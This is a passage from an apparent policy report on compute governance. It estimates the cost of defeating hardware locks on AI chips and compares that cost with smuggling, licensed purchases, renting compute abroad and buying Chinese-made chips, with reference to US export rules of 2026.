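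Security circuits are easier to hide in larger chips. Sony's PlayStation 2 had an accessory lock built partly into its graphics chip. According to Anderson, makers of rival accessories needed several years and millions of dollars to defeat it. If a similar effort unlocked 100,000 AI chips, even $10 million would add only $100 to the cost of each.

*The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025), which proposes a chip with a model's weights built into its circuits, roughly estimates that the equipment to physically reverse engineer an AI chip costs $500,000 to $2 million to buy, or $5,000 to $10,000 a day to rent. This is at most a guide to F, because an attacker who wants to copy a model needs to succeed only once, whereas someone who wants compute has to repeat the attack on every chip.

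The most recent cost measurements come from attacks on trusted execution environments, the walled-off parts of processors used to report on workloads. Defenders of these environments often argued that physical attacks needed expensive laboratory equipment, and earlier work put the cost of one type at around $170,000. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, carried out this type of attack for less than $1,000 with second-hand equipment, by adding a device that observes traffic between a server's processor and its memory. According to Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, the attack takes three minutes once everything is in place, though the attacker must also control the operating system's core.

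Other attacks were cheaper still. In 2025, researchers from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham used a module costing less than €50 to get past Intel's and AMD's protections, and they say the attack leaves no trace. In late 2024, the same team published an attack on AMD's protections that needed only $10 of equipment, according to SecurityWeek. Intel and AMD blocked the 2024 attack with software, but *TEE Anchor* (2026) concludes that the 2025 attacks require changes to the hardware that encrypts memory.

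These prices cover equipment but not the months of expert work. That work is part of F, but the researchers have published their methods, so later attackers will not have to pay for most of it. Intel (2025) considers such attacks out of scope, as does AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), which adds that the company plans no mitigations. Both companies expect customers to rely on guarded data centres, which do not help when the data centre's owner is the attacker, as with a governed chip.

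The results matter most for mechanisms that report on a chip. Chuang and colleagues extracted a key from a fully updated Intel system and used it to forge reports about what was running. They then ran GPU workloads without any protection while passing Nvidia's check, in one case by presenting a report from a different computer. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that physical access could similarly expose the keys used in ping-based location checks. They propose identifying each chip by its physical variations instead, and correctly re-identified up to 100% of chips in small tests. These attacks don't show that someone could defeat an operating lock inside the AI chip as cheaply.

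At the other extreme, some hardware has no known cost to defeat. Petrie and Aarne counted four devices on sale with the US standard's highest rating, level 4, and found no public report of anyone breaking them, though someone had broken an older IBM model. At level 3, according to Anderson, a Swiss army knife is sometimes enough. A buyer can therefore learn little about T from the label "certified secure hardware" without knowing the level, and the certificate may not cover the software.

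Past estimates of T have also become too high over time. Anderson had advised on a programmable chip with defences against every attack then known. A colleague later read its secret keys by observing the faint light from its circuits with a detector sold to amateur astronomers. The equipment cost of the memory attack fell from $170,000 to under $1,000, so a designer who had relied on the older figure would have overestimated it by a factor of more than 170.

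### The missing figures for AI chips

Nobody has published measured values of F, c and y for a hardened lock on an AI chip, and no such lock is yet on sale to test. Petrie and Aarne think that states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, but that the further cost per device is "difficult to estimate". O'Gara and colleagues list protection against such attackers as an open challenge.

The smartcard and server figures cannot fill the gap because they mostly measure F and omit the share of devices ruined. That share hardly matters when the device costs $2, but for a chip that costs tens of thousands of dollars, y may matter more than any other number in the formula.

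Measuring y would also be expensive. At the invented landed cost, 20 test chips alone would cost $900,000. If 15 of them survived the attack, the best estimate of y would be 75%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 51% to 91%. The loss from ruined chips could then be anywhere between about $4,300 and $43,000 per working chip, and the $15,000 ceiling is well inside that range.

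## What does it cost to buy or smuggle chips that have no lock?

The alternative cost (A) is easier to measure than the tampering cost (T) because chips without a hardened lock already trade in China, and researchers and reporters have recorded some of their prices.

### Two meanings of smuggling

The price of a smuggled chip without a lock is a candidate for A, because buying one is an alternative to tampering. If the smuggled chip is governed, the buyer still has to tamper with it, so its price is L. No hardened lock is on sale yet, so for now the price of every smuggled AI chip is a candidate for A.

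The effect of better border enforcement depends on where the cheapest alternative chip comes from. Suppose enforcement adds $10,000 to the cost of bringing in any chip, locked or not. At the invented prices, L rises from $45,000 to $55,000. If the cheapest alternative is also a smuggled chip, A rises from $60,000 to $70,000, so the attacker pays $10,000 more by either route and the hardening ceiling stays at $15,000. If the cheapest alternative is a lock-free chip already inside the country, A stays at $60,000 and the ceiling falls to $5,000. A weaker lock is then enough, because the governed chip costs more to obtain.

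Once governed chips reach the black market, their prices could also provide evidence about T. A buyer who can defeat a lock for $5,000 will pay at most $5,000 extra for a similar chip without one, so a small price gap would suggest a weak lock. If governed chips stopped selling there while similar lock-free chips still sold, the cost of defeating the lock would probably be at or above the ceiling for those buyers.

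### How many chips get through

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed computers containing the company's chips were being smuggled, but he gave no quantity (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the most detailed public estimate, which is that 660,000 H100-equivalents of compute had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about a third of China's total compute.

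Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways, by counting chips diverted from the legitimate supply chain and by counting chips resold to buyers in China. The two counts should roughly agree, because a smuggled chip has to go through both steps.

Epoch AI's diversion estimate starts from indictments and press investigations, which allege that about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, were diverted or went missing. Epoch AI lowers this total to allow for false allegations and chips that never arrived, then raises it to allow for undetected smuggling. The median estimate is about 530,000.

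Epoch AI calculates the resale estimate by multiplying the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells. It assumes there were between 38 and 150 dealers in 2024, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It then adds an allowance for buyers who bring in chips without a dealer, for a median of about 700,000 chips.

Both estimates use Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain input and records the range of totals. Epoch AI combines the two, giving more weight to the diversion estimate because indictments often include quantities.

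The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. If every allegation were true, the total would be about 350,000 H100-equivalents if investigators had found 80% of the trade, and 2.8 million if they had found 10%. The resale estimate is similarly weak because it multiplies an uncertain number of dealers by an even more uncertain volume per dealer.

Earlier estimates were lower, but within Epoch AI's range. Grunewald and Fist of CNAS estimated that smugglers brought in 140,000 chips in 2024, with a 90% interval from 20,000 to 800,000. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, put the total through 2025 at 452,000 H100-equivalents in *How Much Compute Does China Have?* Much of the difference from Epoch AI's figure comes from assumptions about which chips smugglers carried. Epoch AI assumes about half of those smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's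 newer Blackwell generation, whose B200 counts as roughly 2.5 H100s. The agreement between the three estimates is weaker confirmation than it would be if they were independent, because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure for 2024 and Epoch AI modelled its resale estimate on the CNAS method.

### Two cases that dominate the total

Two sets of allegations account for almost nine-tenths of the compute in Epoch AI's list of diverted or missing chips. In the larger, US prosecutors accuse several employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of sending $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that supplied China. Epoch AI converts that sum to about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100-equivalents. The indictment alleges that $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025, and that "most" of the front company's servers went there. Epoch AI therefore assumes that between half and all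 of the servers, by value, were diverted to China.

The other case is Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Bloomberg reported that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia's inspections found the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 could amount to about 111,000 H100-equivalents, but the gap does not prove that they went to China, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none did. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a report for the Washington research group C4ADS, values Megaspeed's Nvidia imports at $4.6 billion and finds that its ultimate owners may have ties to China. AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that Nvidia has found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, and that both Nvidia and the Justice Department are still investigating.

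Most documented transactions are far smaller. Kondi found 50 diverted shipments between 2023 and 2025 that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia on the way to Hong Kong and mainland China. They averaged $268,000 each and totaled $13.4 million, about 0.5% of the value alleged in the Supermicro case. Kondi counted only chips named in trade records, so the true volume is almost certainly higher.

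A firm that needs 1,000 chips could realistically get them from smugglers. One dealer told *The New York Times* in 2024 that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order for 2,000. A laboratory that needs 100,000 H100-equivalents would have to obtain about a fifth of what Epoch AI estimates smugglers brought into China in 2025. Even a scheme as large as the one alleged at Supermicro could supply that many only if most of the servers went to that one laboratory. An order that size would probably also push up prices and attract attention. A broker's $120 million deal for only 2,400 chips was large enough to trigger an on-site inspection by Nvidia.

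### The price of a smuggled chip

Epoch AI suggests that smuggled chips resell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. Particle.news' *Nvidia Seeks TSMC Ramp After Reported Flood of China Orders for H200* lists the H200s that Nvidia sells legally to China at about $27,000 each. On that basis, a smuggled H200 should cost between $40,500 and $54,000.

More recent prices are higher. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report, cites a source who said sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s at the end of October. That was about three times the price a year earlier. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment as China Has Yet to Approve* (2026) describes a cheaper purchase by Northwestern Polytechnical University, which is under US export restrictions. The university's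 procurement notice listed two H200s at 437,350 yuan each. The table converts these prices at about 6.6 yuan to the dollar.

| Purchase or offer | Chips | Approximate price per chip | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three broker deals, reported in 2024–25 | 2,000 to 4,800 per deal | $48,000–$52,000 | Epoch AI |
| Black market, April–July 2025 | 24,000, about 55% of them B200s | $42,000 | Epoch AI |
| University contracts, July 2025–January 2026 | 56, various buyers | $30,000 | Kondi |
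| University procurement, October 2026 | 2 H200s | $66,000 | EconoTimes |
| Server offer, end of October 2026 | 8 H200s | $114,000 | AsiaOne |

These prices are not strictly comparable, because a server includes processors, memory and networking as well as AI chips, and an asking price may differ from the sale price. The 56 chips in Kondi's report were bundled into much larger contracts, which may have hidden part of their cost. Even so, the rise over the past year is too large for these differences to explain. The October server offer comes to more than four times the legal price per chip, well above Epoch AI's range of 1.5 to 2 times.

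Newer chips have become expensive even after adjusting for performance. In mid-2025, the black market's mix of Blackwell and older chips cost about $23,000 per H100-equivalent. By October 2026, sellers were asking more than 20 million yuan, or about $3 million, for a Blackwell server. If the server held eight B200s, that was about $150,000 per H100-equivalent.

The price of a smuggled chip also leaves out some of the buyer's costs. ChinaTalk notes that Nvidia would not service a cluster of smuggled chips and that it is unclear how well other engineers could repair one. Some buyers may also pay for chips that never arrive. If, to use invented rates, one prepaid chip in ten is lost on the way and one in 20 of the rest fails early with no warranty to replace it, the buyer ends up with 0.9 × 0.95 = 85.5% of the chips paid for. Each working H200 would then cost between $47,000 and $63,000 at Epoch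 AI's markup, or about $133,000 at the price in the October server offer.

These figures give a rough upper limit on the hardening ceiling for a buyer whose only alternative is smuggling. Unless they steal it, an unauthorised buyer is unlikely to get a governed chip for less than a licensed customer pays, so L should be at least $27,000 for a chip like the H200. Before any allowance for losses, the ceiling would then be at most $39,000 based on the university's price and $87,000 based on the server offer. Based on the broker deals, where chips with a manufacturer's price of $25,000 or more sold for about $50,000, it would be at most about $25,000. The actual ceiling would be lower in each case, because smugglers would charge a markup on governed chips too.

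### Buying legally

Buying legally is the cheapest way to get chips without a lock when the US and Chinese governments both allow it. In 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell H200s, which US rules had kept out of China, to approved Chinese customers. The US government would take 25% of the proceeds, according to The Standard's *Nvidia considers increasing H200 chip output due to robust China demand*. In January 2026 US officials introduced case-by-case licences, with conditions that include third-party testing and protection against remote use by prohibited parties.

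Chinese demand far exceeded supply. Reuters' *Nvidia Approaches TSMC re China Demand for H200 AI Chips* (2025) reported that Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million H200s for 2026, while Nvidia had 700,000 in stock. In November 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) disclosed that applicants had sought permission to sell 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China, and that US officials had approved more than 879,000. The approved customers included Alibaba and Tencent, which the US government designates as Chinese military companies.

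Beijing then became the main obstacle. Chinese officials want companies to depend less on American technology and buy more Chinese chips. In January they approved imports of several hundred thousand H200s, according to Reuters' *China Approves Import of First Batch of Nvidia H200 Chips* (2026). But in July a US official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached the mainland and Hong Kong, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (2026). That month, The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026) reported that Beijing would let leading AI companies buy H200s, possibly fewer than 200,000 in all. By August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000, a tenth of what Washington had cleared each to buy, according to The Standard.

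Many more chips are just outside the mainland, in Hong Kong. In early November, AsiaOne reported that the city held about 600,000 H200s, almost as much compute as Epoch AI estimates smugglers brought into China through 2025. Chinese regulators have told companies they may use H200s in Hong Kong, but the city lacks the electricity to run most of the licensed chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

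It is unclear who owns this stock. At $27,000 each, 600,000 chips would cost about $16 billion. Yet Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia's licensed sales to China were $2.4 billion in the quarter to 25 October, enough for about 89,000 H200s. Some of the chips may be stock that no customer has paid for, or may have reached Hong Kong through other channels. Nvidia has since stopped shipping licensed H200s to China, and said on 17 November that it had no current plans to resume.

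The stockpile makes A very sensitive to Chinese policy. If Beijing let the chips in and approved buyers could get them for about $27,000 each, those buyers would have no reason to pay to defeat a lock on a similar chip. Their hardening ceiling would fall from a possible $87,000 to zero. A laboratory that needed 100,000 chips could get them from a sixth of the stockpile. Buyers refused by either government would still face black-market prices, though a large legal supply would probably lower those too.

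A licensed purchase leaves a record and comes with conditions, so it suits a company that wants more compute better than one that wants to hide what it is doing. Chinese companies can also buy weaker chips that comply with the export rules. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, with a combined list price above $35 billion, or about $12,000 a card. Comparing that price with an H200's would require knowing how much useful work each card does.

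### The chips already sold

Until the chips already sold wear out or become obsolete, a lock on new chips can raise an attacker's costs only to the price of an equivalent older chip. This limits the lock's value less if the attacker can get only a few older chips.

ChinaTalk estimates that China has compute equivalent to 2.8 million H100s, with a 90% interval of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. A separate ChinaTalk estimate, based on how much compute Chinese companies need to train and run their models, came to almost the same total.

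| Source of China's compute | H100-equivalents (median) |
|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 |
| Computers abroad, used remotely | 1,026,000 |

Foreign chips already in China thus provide about 912,000 H100-equivalents without a hardened lock, or about 1.1 million with Epoch AI's higher figure for smuggling. The firm's 1,000 chips are about 0.1% of the lower total, so it could probably buy them second-hand without much effect on the market. The laboratory's 100,000 are about 11%. Most of these chips are already in use, so the laboratory would have to outbid their owners for a large share of them. A state could requisition the chips instead, but its companies would lose the use of them.

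Almost half of the legally purchased total comes from about 1.5 million H20s, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market with much less processing power but plenty of memory. It takes nearly seven H20s to match an H100's processing rate, so a laboratory would need about 670,000 of them to make up 100,000 H100-equivalents. H20s are much better suited to running models than to training them, and counting them in H100-equivalents understates their value for running models. Chinese buyers paid almost $18 billion for them, or about $80,000 per H100-equivalent. Using that figure as the price of training compute would set A too high.

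The stock of lock-free chips will keep growing until governed chips replace them on the market. CNAS estimates that developing a hardened lock would take at least 18 months, so one started now would not be ready before mid-2028. If smuggling continued at the 2025 rate estimated by Epoch AI, it would add another 1.2 million H100-equivalents between the start of 2026 and mid-2028, bringing the smuggled total to almost 1.9 million. This is an illustration, not a forecast, because Epoch AI thinks that the disruption of several large smuggling operations may have reduced the flow, and that changes in export rules caused part of the increase in 2025.

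## When is renting compute abroad cheaper than breaking a chip?

A company that cannot buy advanced AI chips can still rent them in someone else's data centre. ChinaTalk estimates that rented computers abroad are China's largest source of AI compute, ahead of Chinese-made chips and supplying more than twice as much as smuggling. A renter pays by the hour or the year and never holds the hardware, so an analyst has to convert the price before comparing it with the cost of breaking a governed chip.

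### Four ways to use a chip without buying it

The simplest way to rent compute is through an ordinary cloud account. The customer rents chips by the hour and stops paying when the work is done, which suits a firm that needs 1,000 chips for a few months.

A larger customer can lease a whole cluster for years. Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator* describes a planned cluster worth about $2.5 billion. At roughly 2.5 H100s per chip, the 36,000 chips equal about 90,000 H100s, nearly enough for the laboratory that wants 100,000. A Malaysian company, Aolani Cloud, would own and run the cluster. According to The Decoder, Aolani says its customers don't own the chips or have any claim on them. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Tencent struck a similar deal in December 2025, paying a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion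 for access to 15,000 B200s. It adds that Chinese customers have reserved much of the new capacity in Southeast Asia on contracts of five to seven years.

A Chinese company can also work through a subsidiary abroad. The subsidiary could rent chips as freely as its parent, but since November 2023 it has needed a US licence to buy them. US officials confirmed the licence requirement on 31 May 2026, after some doubt about which rules they were still enforcing (Greenberg Traurig, *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, 2026).

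The last way is to use an intermediary that buys chips and runs them for someone else. Megaspeed, a Singapore company at the centre of one of the largest smuggling allegations, grew out of an offshore venture by the Chinese gaming and cloud firm 7Road, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant*. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites a *New York Times* report that a Megaspeed subsidiary operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia. Regulators can find it hard to tell whether an intermediary's customer is a tenant or the hidden owner of the chips.

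That distinction mattered a lot until last month, because US law restricted buying chips but hardly restricted renting them. In January 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security advised that providing computing power through the cloud fell outside its export regulations, and it repeated this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). King (2026) pointed out in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* that a Chinese company needed approval to buy H200s, reportedly capped at 75,000 per customer, but could rent any number of the newer Blackwell chips, which it could not buy at all.

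### Rent and purchase in one unit

A convenient unit is the price of one H100-equivalent for one hour. Three years contain 26,280 hours, so a chip that costs the invented $60,000 and runs for three years costs $60,000 / 26,280 = $2.28 an hour. That excludes power, hosting and idle time. If P is the price of the chip, H the hours it stays in service, o the hourly cost of power and hosting, and u the share of hours in which the chip does useful work, then:

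owner's cost per useful hour = (P/H + o) / u

If power and hosting cost $0.40 an hour (an invented figure), the $60,000 chip costs $2.68 an hour when used constantly and $3.83 per hour of use when it is busy 70% of the time. A customer who rents by the hour doesn't pay for idle time.

The rental price of a B300, one of Nvidia's latest Blackwell chips, fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November, according to an index cited in The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (2026). The B300 has about the same 8-bit processing rate as the B200, so its rent can also be divided by 2.5.

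| Compute | Price per H100-equivalent-hour | Power and hosting |
|---|---|---|
| $60,000 chip over three years (invented) | $2.28 | Extra |
| ByteDance's Malaysian cluster, cost of the hardware over three years (Tom's Hardware) | $1.06 | Extra |
| Tencent's B200s, if the deal covers three years (Carnegie Endowment) | $1.22 | Probably included |
| B300 rental, end of October 2026 (The Business Times) | $3.09 | Included |
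| B300 rental, 24 November 2026 (The Business Times) | $2.88 | Included |

The Tencent figure is the least certain because it depends on the length of the contract. Over five years it would be $0.73 an hour. Even $1.22 looks low next to the Malaysian cluster, whose hardware alone would cost its owner $1.06 an hour over three years. A provider charging that little would have to expect the chips to earn money for more than three years. Still, a customer who commits to a whole cluster for years plausibly pays far less than the hourly rate.

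The next table compares the November rental price with the cost of buying a governed chip at the invented price of $45,000 and defeating its lock. The last column shows how much of the time the chip would have to be in use for buying to be cheaper than renting.

| Tampering cost (invented) | Governed chip, per hour in constant use | Renting is cheaper if the chip would be busy less than |
|---|---|---|
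| $0 (no lock) | $2.11 | 73% of the time |
| $5,000 | $2.30 | 80% |
| $15,000 | $2.68 | 93% |
| $100,000 | $5.92 | Always cheaper |

Renting by the hour is therefore cheaper than breaking a chip for anyone with irregular work, even if the lock is weak, and much cheaper for a short project. A firm that needs 1,000 H100-equivalents for six months would pay about $12.6 million in rent, against $50 million up front for governed chips with a $5,000 lock. The firm could recover some of the $50 million by selling the chips afterwards, if it found a buyer.

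These rents also imply a value for the alternative cost (A). For a customer who would keep a chip constantly busy for three years, renting at $2.88 an hour is equivalent to buying a chip for about $65,000. That is slightly more than the invented $60,000, so another route would still set the ceiling. For a customer whose chip would be busy 70% of the time, the equivalent price is only $42,000, which is less than the landed cost of a governed chip, so the hardening ceiling is negative. A lease at $1.22 an hour would be equivalent to buying a chip for about $21,500, so a customer who could sign one would have no reason to break a $45,000 chip just to get compute.

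If the $60,000 chip lasts five years instead of three, it costs $1.37 an hour rather than $2.28, which favours buying. On the other hand, the B300 has much more memory than an H100, and H100-equivalents don't account for memory, so a rented B300 is better value for running models than the table shows.

### How much Chinese companies rent

Nobody has counted how much compute cloud providers rent to Chinese customers in total. The providers do not publish the figure, and King knows of none that reports it to the US government.

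King estimated upper and lower bounds on the amount of compute available for rent. The upper bound starts from the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide between 2022 and 2025. Excluding sales to China and to companies that do not offer cloud services leaves about 16 million, and excluding the compute that American frontier laboratories use leaves about 11 million. Further adjustments reduce this to about 9 million. The lower bound, 670,000, comes from press reports of actual rentals, and King thinks the true figure is probably close to it. ChinaTalk's simulation gave about 1 million.

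The upper bound is over three times ChinaTalk's estimate of all the compute China has, so it is more useful as a measure of the rental market than as an estimate of China's share. The laboratory's 100,000 H100-equivalents are about 1% of that market but about 15% of the compute that Epoch AI estimates smugglers brought into China through 2025, so a large buyer would run short of smuggled chips long before it ran short of chips to rent.

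Chinese companies have used this capacity for their main models. TechSpot reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have been moving training offshore since April 2025, when the US tightened controls on the H20. Carnegie counts at least 11 state-linked Chinese entities that have sought restricted US technology through cloud services in third countries.

The most disputed case is Moonshot, the Beijing laboratory behind the Kimi models. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, said that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and had used others in Thailand, probably to train its models. ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that he thought this broke US export rules. Nvidia's chief executive disagreed, according to *White House* (Stan, 2026). Under the Bureau's advice from 2009 and 2014, Moonshot could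 lawfully have rented the chips in Thailand but would have needed a licence to buy them.

### The rule of 19 November 2026

The Bureau's new rule closes much of this gap indirectly, by controlling the chips. It leaves mostly intact the old position that selling computing time is not an export. Anyone who ships or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that rents more than the threshold of about 760 H100s to Chinese-headquartered companies. Officials will decide applications case by case.

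According to Morrison Foerster, the threshold applies in aggregate, so several Chinese customers at one site may have to share it. Sites count as linked if they pool resources and balance work between them as one system. The Bureau of Industry and Security expects data centres, foundries and exporters to investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners. It also threatens import restrictions and tighter chip controls against countries that tolerate evasion.

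Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. The stated penalty for continuing without one is "future export restrictions", which is a serious threat to a company planning to expand but less so to one that already has all the chips it wants. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's statements about the legality of earlier deployments contestable, so there may also be disputes about past leases.

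An exemption covers commercial recommender systems, the software that picks products for shoppers or posts for social media users. ByteDance and Alibaba run such systems on a huge scale. An official who knows only where the chips are and who rents them cannot tell whether the exemption applies, because it depends on what the chips are computing.

Nvidia began pressing its customers before the rule came out. In early November it reportedly told foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). Yicai Global reported on 1 December that, after the rule took effect, Nvidia told partners in Southeast Asia it was temporarily suspending shipments (*SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply*, 2026).

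The rule affects the two private attackers very differently. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero, in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (2026), considers the threshold low enough to cover almost any AI data centre. That holds for the laboratory, since 760 H100s are less than 1% of what it needs. But the firm that wanted 1,000 H100s for three months could do the same work on 760 in about four, and its provider would not need a licence under this rule if the site had no other Chinese customers. The rule may even have made this cheaper. Asian data centres are now trying to sell their spare capacity to Americans, according to Stan (2026), in *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers*. The 7% fall in B300 rents benefits every customer they may still serve under the rule. Some of that fall may have other causes, since rents fluctuate anyway and the October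 index price predates the rule by less than three weeks.

Congress has done less. In June 2026 Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud providers report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). Voluntary reporting adds little to a rule that already requires checks on customers, but a statute would be harder to reverse than a department rule. The Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for chips, in January 2025, abandoned it four months later and formally rescinded it in the same document that created the new controls on renting.

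### Is a rented chip ungoverned?

Whether renting counts as an alternative route depends on what the lock is meant to enforce. Suppose the lock is a location check on every chip in a Malaysian data centre. The chips pass because they are in Malaysia, even when a company in Beijing is renting them remotely. If the rule is meant to keep advanced compute from Chinese companies, that company has avoided it without tampering with a chip.

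A usage meter, by contrast, counts operations wherever the customer is. If the law caps the size of training runs, a rented chip with a working meter is subject to the same cap as a purchased one. Moving to that data centre would not free the customer from the rule, so its rental price should not enter into A. An operating licence falls somewhere between the two. The regulator can stop the chip by declining to renew its licence, but first has to learn who is using the chip and cannot get that information from the chip itself.

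A rented governed chip is also harder for its user to attack, because it sits in someone else's building. That protection disappears if the owner is complicit. A data centre company whose business depends on forbidden customers has the same physical access as a smuggler, and can spread the cost of breaking the chips over all its customers.

A chip has no way to identify its user, so governing rented compute depends on checking customers' identities. Banks have long had to verify who their clients are, a practice called "know your customer" or KYC, and the same approach is spreading to compute. When the Bureau of Industry and Security allowed H200 sales to China in January 2026, it required buyers to screen remote users and applicants to list remote users in China and seven other places. Some providers already have strict checks. Reviewers testing cloud companies for Nanos, Nishball and Patel's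 *ClusterMAX 2.0* could not rent a single chip from Bitdeer, a Singapore provider, because of its identity checks. But a company set up to hide its customers would not apply such checks strictly, and checking a customer's name reveals little if the customer is a shell company.

### The case for renting rather than selling

Janet Egan and Lennart Heim made the best-known argument for this approach in 2023, when they proposed identity checks for large compute customers. A government that controls chip sales can only allow or block each one, and it cannot easily take a chip back once it is sold. A provider that rents out compute over a network can limit how much a customer gets, keep records that show a large training run under way, and suspend the account at any time. On this view, letting a rival rent chips is safer than letting it own them, and a rival that comes to depend on rented chips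 gives the provider leverage.

Recent events offer some support. People familiar with Moonshot told The Business Times that the company expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas compute. Z.AI, another Chinese laboratory, may have to delay its next flagship model into 2027 because of the new restrictions. These would be large effects from a rule that did not require anyone to seize a chip. However, the rule's effect is hard to measure because these are forecasts from unnamed sources, and American companies' defences against copying of their models had already slowed Z.AI.

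The main reply is that suspending an account does not undo the training already done. At the November price, a laboratory could rent 100,000 H100-equivalents for a 90-day training run for about $620 million, roughly an eighth of the $5 billion it would pay for the same number of governed chips with a $5,000 lock. When the run ends, the laboratory takes the finished model home and no longer needs the cluster for training. Cutting off access therefore helps only if somebody notices the run and acts within those 90 days. Egan and Heim's records are meant to make that possible, but King found no sign that the US government even knew how much Chinese companies were renting in total.

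Cutting off a customer also depends on the cloud company. The US government has the most influence over American cloud companies, but much of the documented renting happens through Asian ones that built their business on Chinese demand. Suspending a five-year customer hurts those Asian companies too. Until November, the US government made little use of the leverage that renting was supposed to give it, while Chinese laboratories trained on chips better than any they could legally buy. The argument for renting over selling is much stronger with the identity checks that Egan and Heim wanted than without them.

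### What the renter risks

A rental price also leaves out the chance that the service will stop. Chinese AI companies were hurrying to reserve Nvidia capacity a week before the rule took effect because they feared new limits on remote use, according to The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026).

Renting may still be cheaper despite this risk. Suppose that a laboratory leases at $1.22 an hour, loses access after a year, and then uses $60,000 chips for two years at $2.68 an hour, counting only those two years' share of their cost. Its average is $2.19 an hour, still less than if it had owned chips from the start. But the laboratory would lose months finding and installing the new chips, and every other Chinese tenant would be looking for them at the same time, which could push the price far above $60,000. For a laboratory racing its competitors, the delay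 that Moonshot expects probably matters more than the money.

Renters also have to trust the data centre's operator, who can physically reach the machines that hold their code, training data and model. Encryption inside the processor offers limited protection, because researchers have defeated it cheaply on servers. A company offering a chatbot might accept the risk, but a military or intelligence service might well pay more for chips on its own territory than put its work in a foreign building, perhaps within reach of the government it most wants to keep out. For a state with these concerns, the relevant A could be the price of smuggled or Chinese-made chips, even when renting is much cheaper.

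Finally, a renter can use only the clusters that someone has built and is willing to lease whole. Before November, ByteDance could plan for 90,000 H100-equivalents in one place. A customer who now stays below the threshold at several unconnected sites could use them to run finished models, because that work divides easily into separate jobs. Training one large model is much harder to divide, and connecting the sites would make them count as one.

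## What does useful compute cost on Chinese-made chips?

A Chinese company that can neither rent nor smuggle Nvidia chips can still buy domestic ones, which have no built-in American restrictions. By ChinaTalk's count, Huawei's Ascend chips account for about 78% of the 904,000 H100-equivalents of compute from Chinese makers. Alibaba's chip arm, T-Head, has sold 470,000 chips, but each provides only about 0.15 times the compute of an H100.

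Judged by peak processing rate alone, some Ascends look cheaper than anything an unauthorised buyer can get from Nvidia. But the buyer wants finished work, and a fuller measure of its price is:

cost per useful operation = (P + S + E/N + oH) / (R × m × a × H)

P is the chip's price, o its hourly running cost and H its hours in service, as in the comparison with renting. S is the chip's share of the cost of servers and networking. E is the one-off cost of adapting software, spread over N chips. R is the chip's peak operations per hour. Utilisation (m) is the share of that peak that goes into useful calculation while the chip is running, and uptime (a) is the share of hours in which it is running. The price per peak operation is just P divided by R.

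### Prices on paper

The Ascend prices below are minimums given by sources in Reuters' *China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026). The B300 price is Epoch AI's estimate, and the H200 price is what licensed Chinese customers pay.

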